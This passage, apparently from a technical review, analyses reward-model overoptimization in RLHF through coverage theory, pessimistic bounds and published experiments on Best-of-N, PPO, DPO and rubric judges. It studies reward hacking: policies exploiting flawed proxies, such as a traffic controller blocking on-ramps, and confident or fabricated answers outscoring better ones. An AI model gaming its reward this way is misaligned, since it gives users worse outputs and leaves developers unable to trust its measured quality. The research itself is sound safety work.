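The reweighting matters when the judge overrates some bad outputs more than others. In a simulation with four bad outputs that the judge overrated to different degrees, the judge-optimized policy almost always produced the most overrated one. Labels on that policy's responses corrected only that error, and regret stayed above 3.4, compared with 4.0 for the uncorrected judge. After 64 envelope labels, regret was below 0.2. Iterated RLHF would probably find the other three errors too, but each would take another round of training and labelling.

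### Limits of new labels

Envelope sampling relies on the judge being close to the truth, which a developer usually can't verify. The paper recommends setting $M$ to roughly the typical gap between judge and truth on the judge-optimized policy's responses, but measuring that gap requires expert labels on those responses. The simulations used the true reward to set both limits.

If the limits are too small, the envelope can miss the responses that matter. With $S/\beta = 5$, a response that the judge-optimized policy gives once in a billion tries comes up at most about once in 7 million draws from the envelope, so an excellent response that the judge badly underrates will stay unlabelled. Larger limits spread the labels over more rare responses, most of them harmless. In a simulation with 17 outputs, four of them bad and equally overrated, 16 envelope labels were no better than 16 base-model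 labels. A language model has far more rare outputs than that, and a developer who can't sample them all has to assume that the judge is nearly right about most of them.

Labels also cost money, which is why developers use judges and reward models. Iterated RLHF needs new labels and a new training run in every round. Envelope sampling needs fewer labels, but it adds a training run against the uncorrected judge, and the developer has to throw the result away.

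In most of these experiments, a model supplied the labels that people would supply in practice. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, the simulated labeller was also the measure of true reward, so it could never be wrong. In the clinical experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra both labelled the notes and graded the final results, so its consistent mistakes would not show up in the scores. People are likely to find optimized responses harder to judge than ordinary ones, because optimization selects for whatever looks good to the judge, and some of that will also look good to a tired physician. If labellers make the same mistake every time, more labels on the right responses will only make the reward model reproduce that mistake more precisely.

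## Does poor coverage cause missed gains or real harm?

The lower bounds prove that every method can have high regret against some better policy. Overoptimization is a fall in true reward while the score rises, which is a different thing. The barrier view's sixth premise connects the two by assuming that the regret shows up as a fall. Three separate claims are easy to confuse here:

- **Missed gains:** the learner doesn't find the best policy.
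- **Harm:** the learned policy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy.
- **Mistracking:** the reward model's score stops following true reward.

Some researchers reserve the term "reward hacking" for harm. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define it as occurring when a policy optimized for a proxy, such as a reward model, earns less true reward than a base policy (here, the reference policy). They also require the proxy to correlate positively with true reward on the base policy's behavior, since otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold. If training raises true reward from the reference policy's 0.5 to 0.8 and it then falls to 0.7, that is overoptimization in the usual sense, but it isn't reward hacking under this definition because the policy still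 earns more than the reference policy.

### Three errors of the same size

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are unusual, and the reward model correctly scores all the others 0.5. In each row of this table, the reward model is wrong by 0.5 on the unusual responses, so its root-mean-square error is 0.05. A greedy optimizer returns only the highest-scoring responses. The changes are relative to the reference policy.

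| Unusual responses | Change in score | Change in true reward | Regret against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6, worth 0.1 | +0.10 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score 0.4, worth 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Score 1.0, worth 0.5 | +0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the reward model overrates bad responses, the optimizer produces only those responses, and true reward collapses. Keeping the reference policy would avoid this loss and forgo a gain of only 0.004, the most any policy could add. When the reward model instead underrates excellent responses, the optimizer avoids them, which gives the same regret but practically no harm. In the last row, the score is badly inflated, but no one is worse off.

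The regret of 0.40 has a different cause in each of the first two rows. Where the unusual responses are bad, the best policy leaves them out. The data cover that policy almost perfectly, with a coverage coefficient of about 1.01, so a more cautious optimizer could nearly match it. Where the unusual responses are excellent, the best policy gives only those responses, and the data cover it poorly, with a coefficient of 100. Poor coverage therefore leads to missed gains when it affects the policy a developer wants. It leads to harm when the optimizer produces a poorly covered policy, which a developer can prevent by not moving to such a policy.

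### Why no lower bound can force harm

A lower bound has to hold for every method, including one that ignores the reward model and keeps the reference policy. Because that method never does harm, no such bound can prove that harm is unavoidable.

Huang and colleagues' proof of Proposition 2.3 is consistent with this, because harm occurs in it only if the algorithm moves away from the reference policy. If the reward model is uninformative, true reward can then fall by as much as $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)-1}$, which is 0.245 when $C(\hat\pi)=25$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

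A policy with high regret can still improve on the reference policy. In the two-world example with tables and dialogues, the policy that splits its answers between the formats has a regret of 0.25 but beats the reference policy by 0.245 in both worlds.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concludes that reward hacking will not happen if the dataset covers a high-quality policy well, because its pessimistic method then finds a policy of comparable quality. This is right about large losses, but a single-policy guarantee still allows the learned policy to be slightly worse than the reference policy.

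The remaining loss can be noticeable. Suppose a developer uses the penalty $\beta\,C(\pi)$ with $\beta = 0.005$, the right value for competing with a comparator whose coefficient is 25 when the error is 0.05. Suppose also that 1% of responses score 0.25 above all the others but have a true reward 0.25 lower. Optimizing the penalized score raises their share to 26% and lowers average true reward by 0.06. A stronger penalty would reduce this loss but make it harder to match the comparator.

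Another kind of pessimism removes the loss. It judges each policy by its worst plausible improvement over the reference policy, instead of its worst plausible reward. The reference policy's improvement over itself is zero whatever the truth is, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement can't be negative. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains, the learned policy is therefore never worse than the reference policy if the truth is among the possibilities the method considers.

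### Guaranteeing an improvement

Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the difference between two policies gives a simple test for harm. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for a policy's average score. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}.$$

If the gain in score exceeds the last term, true reward must have risen. In the example with overrated bad responses, the greedy policy gains 0.10 in score, but the last term is about 0.50. The bound therefore allows true reward to fall by 0.40, and it does fall by that much. An optimizer that maximized the right-hand side instead of the score would stay at the reference policy, because moving any probability to the overrated responses would raise the last term by five times as much as it raised the score.

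Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version based on the correlation $\rho$ between score and true reward on the reference policy's responses:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma^\star} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,(C(\pi)-1)}\right),$$

where $\sigma^\star$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of true reward and score on those responses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gets a similar bound by optimizing against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy.

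This version doesn't apply directly to the example, where the correlation is −1 because all the ordinary responses are tied. But suppose half of the ordinary responses have both a score and a true value of 0.45, and the other half have 0.55 for both. The correlation is then 0.64, which is respectable for a proxy, but the greedy optimizer still loses 0.40. Maximizing the bound gives a policy that produces the better ordinary responses about 97% of the time and the overrated ones about 3% of the time. The guaranteed improvement is 0.023, and the actual improvement is 0.04 out of a possible 0.054.

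For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both score and true reward, yet the bound never rises above zero, so it can't guarantee any improvement. In one of these problems, part of the correlation comes from differences between situations, which no policy can change. A reward model would have this weakness if its scores mostly reflected how easy each prompt is, which doesn't help choose between responses to the same prompt.

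Their experiments show both harm and missed gains. They optimized policies for flawed proxies in several simulated tasks and measured the true reward. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The optimized policy blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Best chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
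|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Optimization without a penalty did severe harm in every task, and the best penalty prevented it. The missed gains varied much more. With the penalty, policies achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic control and insulin dosing, but only 16% in the pandemic task. For RLHF, the penalty avoided a loss of 7.2 points and produced a gain of 0.6. (The true reward there was a larger reward model. The experimenters didn't train on it because strong optimization could exploit that model too.)

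The table shows results for the penalty strength, out of several tried, that gave the highest true reward, which a developer working offline can't measure. The proxies in the tasks outside RLHF were flawed by design, so those results show that a penalty can prevent harm, but not that scarce labels caused the harm.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports failing to reproduce published results for chi-squared regularization. It concludes that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent offline overoptimization, and that stability depends on the learning rate, model capacity and the margin by which training separates preferred from rejected responses. The guarantees describe the exact solution of an optimization problem, which a real training run may not reach.

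### How much gain the data can guarantee

Suppose a share $g$ of the reference policy's responses is good. A comparator that gives only those responses, in the same relative proportions, has a coverage coefficient of $1/g$, so the regret bound is of the order of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{g}$. With an error of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 0.25 if 4% of responses are good. If only 0.01% are good, it is 5, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1 because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

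Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent large regret in the rarer case. In the two-world construction with sets of 0.01% and a gap of 1, every method still has a regret of at least 0.5 in some world, even with an error of 0.01.

Improvement over the reference policy is certain when the comparator's advantage over that policy exceeds the regret bound. Suppose good responses are better than the others by a fixed gap, so the comparator's advantage is the gap times $1-g$. With the pessimistic bound of $2\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)-1}\cdot\varepsilon$ and an error of 0.05, this gives the following rough thresholds.

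| Gap in true reward | Share of good responses needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | more than 1% |
| 0.5 | more than 4.2% |
| 0.2 | no share is enough |

These thresholds depend on the constant 2, and a particular reward model may well do better than the worst case. But they show why a reward model that helps remove obvious failures may guarantee nothing when the remaining differences in quality are small.

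*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that pessimism can steer a policy away from valuable responses. This loss is hard to notice because the better responses never appear in the policy's output, whereas anyone who reads the output of a collapsed policy can see the problem.

### When keeping the reference policy is not enough

Defenders of better algorithms can argue that if harm is avoidable, so is overoptimization. They are right if overoptimization means a fall in true reward. A developer can always decline to optimize, and a good pessimistic method does at least nearly as well as not optimizing, and sometimes much better.

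But a developer optimizes a model because the reference policy isn't good enough. If it solves a task only once in 10,000 tries, the developer can't build a product on it. Laidlaw and colleagues guarantee a near-optimal result only when the base policy is already near-optimal or falls short by no more than the improvement their bound can certify. A developer who needs a much larger improvement has to move to responses that the data hardly cover and accept a risk of harm that the data can't rule out. This is a serious limit, but it doesn't show that true reward must fall.

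Aiming for low regret can mean accepting a risk of harm. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer worth 0.5 and, given the data, a new answer could plausibly be worth anything from 0.3 to 1. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret gives the new answer 71% of the time. If that answer turns out to be worth 0.3, true reward falls by 0.14. A developer who wants to rule out any fall would keep the old answer and might miss a gain of 0.5. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* treats the choice between such objectives as a matter of preference, which coverage theory cannot settle.

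The barrier view is also right that all these guarantees concern average reward. A policy can gain 0.02 on 99% of prompts and lose 0.5 on the rest, and its average still rises. Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If the reference policy gives some dangerous response once in a million tries, a policy with a coverage coefficient of 2 can give it about once in a thousand. On a scale from 0 to 1, this lowers average reward by at most 0.001, which a small improvement elsewhere would hide. But a service that answers a million prompts a day could then give about 1,000 dangerous responses a day instead of one.

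If rewards reflect how bad disasters really are, the guarantee accounts for that harm but becomes much weaker. Suppose the dangerous response is worth −1,000 and the reward model scores it as ordinary. That mistake alone raises the root-mean-square error to about 1. Even for a policy with a coefficient of 2, the bound then allows a loss as large as the range of ordinary rewards. The developer probably wouldn't know about the mistake, because a sample of 100,000 responses from the reference policy has a 90% chance of not containing the dangerous one.

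## Does coverage explain the overoptimization seen in experiments?

The constructed examples show that poor coverage can cause overoptimization, but not that it caused the overoptimization measured in experiments. If it did, true reward should fall further as the optimized policy's coverage coefficient grows, and should not fall where coverage is good. Labeling responses that the policy moves towards should also reduce the fall more than labeling the same number of other responses.

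The experiments on iterated RLHF and envelope sampling support the prediction about labels. In both, labels on an optimized policy's responses prevented damage that a similar number of labels on reference responses didn't. The other two predictions are harder to check, because the main experiments on overoptimization report KL divergence instead of the coverage coefficient.

### The first scaling curves

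Measuring true reward throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each smaller model, using Best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

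The gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the improvement wears off. Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the strength of a penalty. The Best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a reward of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance at which true reward peaks and the reward at that peak. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 draws, and it still held at 60,000.

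Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also raised the peak gold score and reduced overoptimization, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, while training four times on the same labels made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

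Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mostly to the policy leaving the distribution the reward model was trained on. They have a good argument for this. Independent, normally distributed scoring errors, as in the earlier example with 1,000 responses, shrink the gain in true reward but don't reverse it. A decline requires a different kind of error, and errors that grow as the policy moves away from the labelled responses are an obvious candidate.

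### How far the worst case is from the measurements

For Best-of-N, the coverage coefficient $C$ is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$, when no two responses tie. From 1,000 to 60,000 draws, $C$ grows 60-fold, and the bound $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ on the average reward-model error grows by a factor of 7.7. The term in the fitted curve that lowers true reward, $\beta d^2$, grows by a factor of only 1.7. True reward falls as coverage gets worse, as predicted, but much more slowly than the worst case allows.

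The mismatch is larger for reinforcement learning. A policy's coverage coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a divergence of 6 nats means a coefficient of 400 or more, and at that level an error of 0.05 makes the bound uninformative. In the first round of the iterated RLHF experiments, however, true reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats, where the coefficient is at least $10^{86}$. A bound that becomes uninformative at 6 nats can't explain why the collapse came at about 200. The collapse point depends on how well the reward model generalizes, which density ratios don't measure.

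KL divergence isn't a reliable substitute for the coverage coefficient either. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than Best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the reward model's score.

### Newer models and more labels

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, ran Best-of-N with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score at any $N$.

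This peak grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for growth with $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for growth with $M$. Growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the square root fit better by a statistically significant margin only for the larger reward models. The pattern was similar when the experimenters reweighted responses by the exponential of their scores, which imitates KL-penalized training.

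The theory behind the formula assumes very poor generalization. Every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, so labels on some responses reveal nothing about others. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ is relevant to any given prompt. A learner can do no better than find the best of these, which limits its average gain to

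$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

If $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%.

The coverage bound for Best-of-N leads to the same law. The average reward-model error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, so $N$ can grow in proportion to $M$ without loosening the bound. The best of $N$ normally distributed rewards is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average, so the gain that is safe to pursue grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

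This is some of the best evidence that the number of labels limits what optimization can achieve. But the law caps gains without implying that true reward has to fall. In their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use a reward model that gives each response its expected true reward given the labels. Any policy's average score then equals its average true reward, so overoptimization can't happen. The experiment drew all its labels from the same reference policy, so it tested how many labels a developer needs and not which ones. It didn't test human labels or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

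### The same data in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested coverage more directly. They compared two ways of using one set of comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 11 billion parameters. The offline method trained a policy on the comparisons themselves, using IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. The online method first trained a preference model on them, then applied the same loss to fresh responses from the current policy, with the preference model picking the winners. (Nobody added gold labels, so both methods are offline in the sense used here.)

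Online and offline training both overoptimized on all four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak win rate. One possible reason was that its responses had broader coverage. To test this, the experimenters saved all the responses and verdicts from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. Training on the saved data in its original order reproduces the online policy, apart from small hardware differences, so the two runs differed only in the order of the data.

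The shuffled data hardly helped, and coverage doesn't easily explain why, because the data include responses from every stage of the online run. If the policy barely changed during the last tenth of the run, no response is more than about ten times as likely under the final policy as in the shuffled data. A method with a single-policy coverage guarantee should then come reasonably close to the online result. IPO has no such guarantee, so the failure fits the algorithmic explanation well.

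Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. When the final online policy generated both responses in each pair and the gold model labelled them, offline training still produced a policy with a low win rate, far below the online policy's. Training worked better on pairs with at least one response from the starting policy.

On the chat dataset, however, shuffled data nearly closed the gap. It also closed the gap when plain imitation of the winning response replaced IPO, and it came closer to closing it with larger policies on two of three tasks. So coverage mattered more when the loss function or the model made better use of the data.

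The experiment also does not settle why online training overoptimizes. A preference model trained on the original comparisons produced the verdicts in the saved data, so shuffling that data tests the effect of response coverage but not of gold-label coverage. Tang and colleagues have evidence that gold-label coverage matters. The preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, and they think this partly explains the decline in true quality.

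### Getting worse during the first pass

Models trained with methods such as DPO can start to get worse before one full pass through the training data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarization data. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths, with GPT-4 as the judge. With weaker penalties, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well.

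During a first pass every comparison is new, so the policy can't be memorizing examples it has already seen. A simple shortage of labels is also a poor explanation for the result. Under the $\sqrt{C/N}$ law, a method that uses labels well should do better with all of them than with a quarter of them, but these methods did worse.

The number of training steps rises with the number of labels, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. One could separate them by training one policy on the full data once and another on the first quarter four times. If both policies decline equally, the extra steps caused the decline rather than anything about the labels.

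Rafailov and colleagues prefer an explanation based on coverage, similar to the one Song and colleagues give for DPO, in which the comparisons don't determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data. In a toy problem with a single comparison between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

But the choice of method and model also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model overoptimized very little when trained with IPO. The labels were the same, so their coverage can't explain that difference. Nguyen and colleagues blame the loss function and give a small example with four possible responses. Once the policy is far from the reference policy, where a penalty is most needed, the regularizing part of the loss can push in the opposite direction to a true KL penalty.

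Both explanations are probably partly right. Where coverage is missing, the data don't determine the policy's behavior, so that behavior depends on the algorithm.

### Which errors matter

The bound $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ depends on the size of the reward model's errors but not on where they occur. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) that where the errors occur matters most. Their theory assumes that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the reference policy's responses, and that the reward model uses the same set of scores but assigns them to the wrong responses.

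For example, suppose the reward model scores half of the responses exactly right and ranks the other half, either the better or the worse one, in reverse. The root-mean-square error is 0.20 in both cases. The optimized policy's coverage coefficient is also the same, because it depends only on how the scores are distributed. The table shows how KL-penalized optimization changes the true reward, which is 0.50 for the reference policy.

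| Penalty $\beta$ | Coverage coefficient | No errors | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Only the last column shows overoptimization. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses, and that a reward model that ranks the top 40% correctly is nearly as good as a perfect one.

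That conclusion needs a qualification, because in their theory two responses with the same true reward always get the same score. A flattering but worthless answer therefore can't score far above other worthless answers. In the earlier example of resets, one such response in 10,000 was enough to ruin the policy. The errors that matter are those among high-scoring responses, some of which may be bad.

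Their experiments used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between sample answers. Qwen3-8B-Base trained against the resulting scores, and the table shows how often its answers beat those of the stronger Qwen3-8B.

| How GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics | Health prompts | Finance prompts |
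|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs of excellent, more varied answers | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Better examples also reduced overoptimization in longer runs. This supports the prediction that information about the poorly covered region helps more than information from elsewhere. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so the win rates wouldn't reveal its blind spots. Scores also rose from 0.30 to 0.35 on a separate health benchmark with criteria written by experts.

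The experiments in the Best-of-N paper also suggest that the location of errors matters. Best-of-N has a coverage coefficient of about $N/2$ whichever reward model it uses, yet on the same math problems and with the same base policy, it did harm with the weakest reward model and none with the strongest. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues generate about 20,000 responses per prompt and examine how reward models score samples from each base policy. They observe that some combinations of task and policy look closer to what a given reward model was trained on, and they expect Best-of-N to work well there. This would be coverage in a looser sense, by the reward model's training data instead of the base policy. That reading is plausible, but it is based on how the scores look, not on a measurement of that coverage.

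### When the labellers are wrong

Some overoptimization would remain even with perfect coverage. Suppose labellers can't check a factual claim and score confident answers 0.3 points too high. A reward model that learns their judgements perfectly will make the same error, and an optimized policy will prefer a confident answer to a less confident one that is up to 0.3 points better. More labels from the same people wouldn't fix this, whichever responses they judge.

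Random mistakes are much less serious. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the peak reward still grew with the number of comparisons in roughly the same way. Systematic mistakes don't average out, and experiments with a gold model can't detect them. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

To separate labeller error from poor coverage, a developer could have ordinary labellers judge an optimized policy's responses, have experts judge the same responses with plenty of time and reference material, and then retrain the reward model on the ordinary labels only. If poor coverage was the problem, the retrained model should agree with both groups. If it agrees with the ordinary labellers but still disagrees with the experts, the problem is labeller error.

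### When the preference model is wrong

The Bradley-Terry model treats everyone's verdicts as coming from one shared reward. Suppose instead that 70% of people find response $a$ better than $b$ by 1 point, while the other 30% find it worse by 4 points. Each person individually follows the Bradley-Terry model, so $a$ wins

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) \approx 52\%$$

of comparisons. The fitted reward model scores $a$ slightly higher, by 0.07, but on average people value it 0.5 points less. Optimization raises the score and lowers average true reward.

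A million more comparisons would only confirm the 52%. The developer needs a different kind of data, such as ratings of how much better a response is or a record of who gave each verdict. The model is also wrong for the circular preferences discussed earlier, but in that case new comparisons with the missing rival would help.

Testing the Bradley-Terry model takes a few responses and thousands of verdicts on every pair of them. Under the model, the log-odds that $a$ beats $c$ equal the log-odds that $a$ beats $b$ plus the log-odds that $b$ beats $c$. If this equality clearly fails after thousands of verdicts on each pair, poor coverage can't be the reason. Passing the test doesn't prove the model is right, since a mixed population can pass by chance.

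### When the reward model is too simple

A reward model may also be unable to represent the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes reward models as a lossy compression of what people want. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument that looks like one, can get the same score. The survey calls reward hacking inevitable for this reason. Unlike the barrier view's argument, this one doesn't depend on which responses people labelled.

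Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. The model works well on reference responses of 100 to 300 words, and more labels on such responses only make its estimate of the upward slope more precise. Labels on 1,000-word responses would flatten the line but make the model worse at judging short responses.

This is consistent with the experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which larger reward models held up better under optimization with the same labels and starting policy. Larger models may also simply generalize better from the same labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave the reward model access to the policy's internal representations and kept updating it during training, without new labels. This raised win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0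 percentage points, so the original labels evidently weren't the only limit on the reward model.

A developer could test for limited capacity by collecting many labels on an optimized policy's responses and training a small and a large reward model on all of them. If the small model keeps making errors on its training pairs and the large one doesn't, more labels won't fix those errors. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the smallest reward model followed the same rising curve up to 300,000 comparisons, so the number of labels was probably still a limit at that scale.
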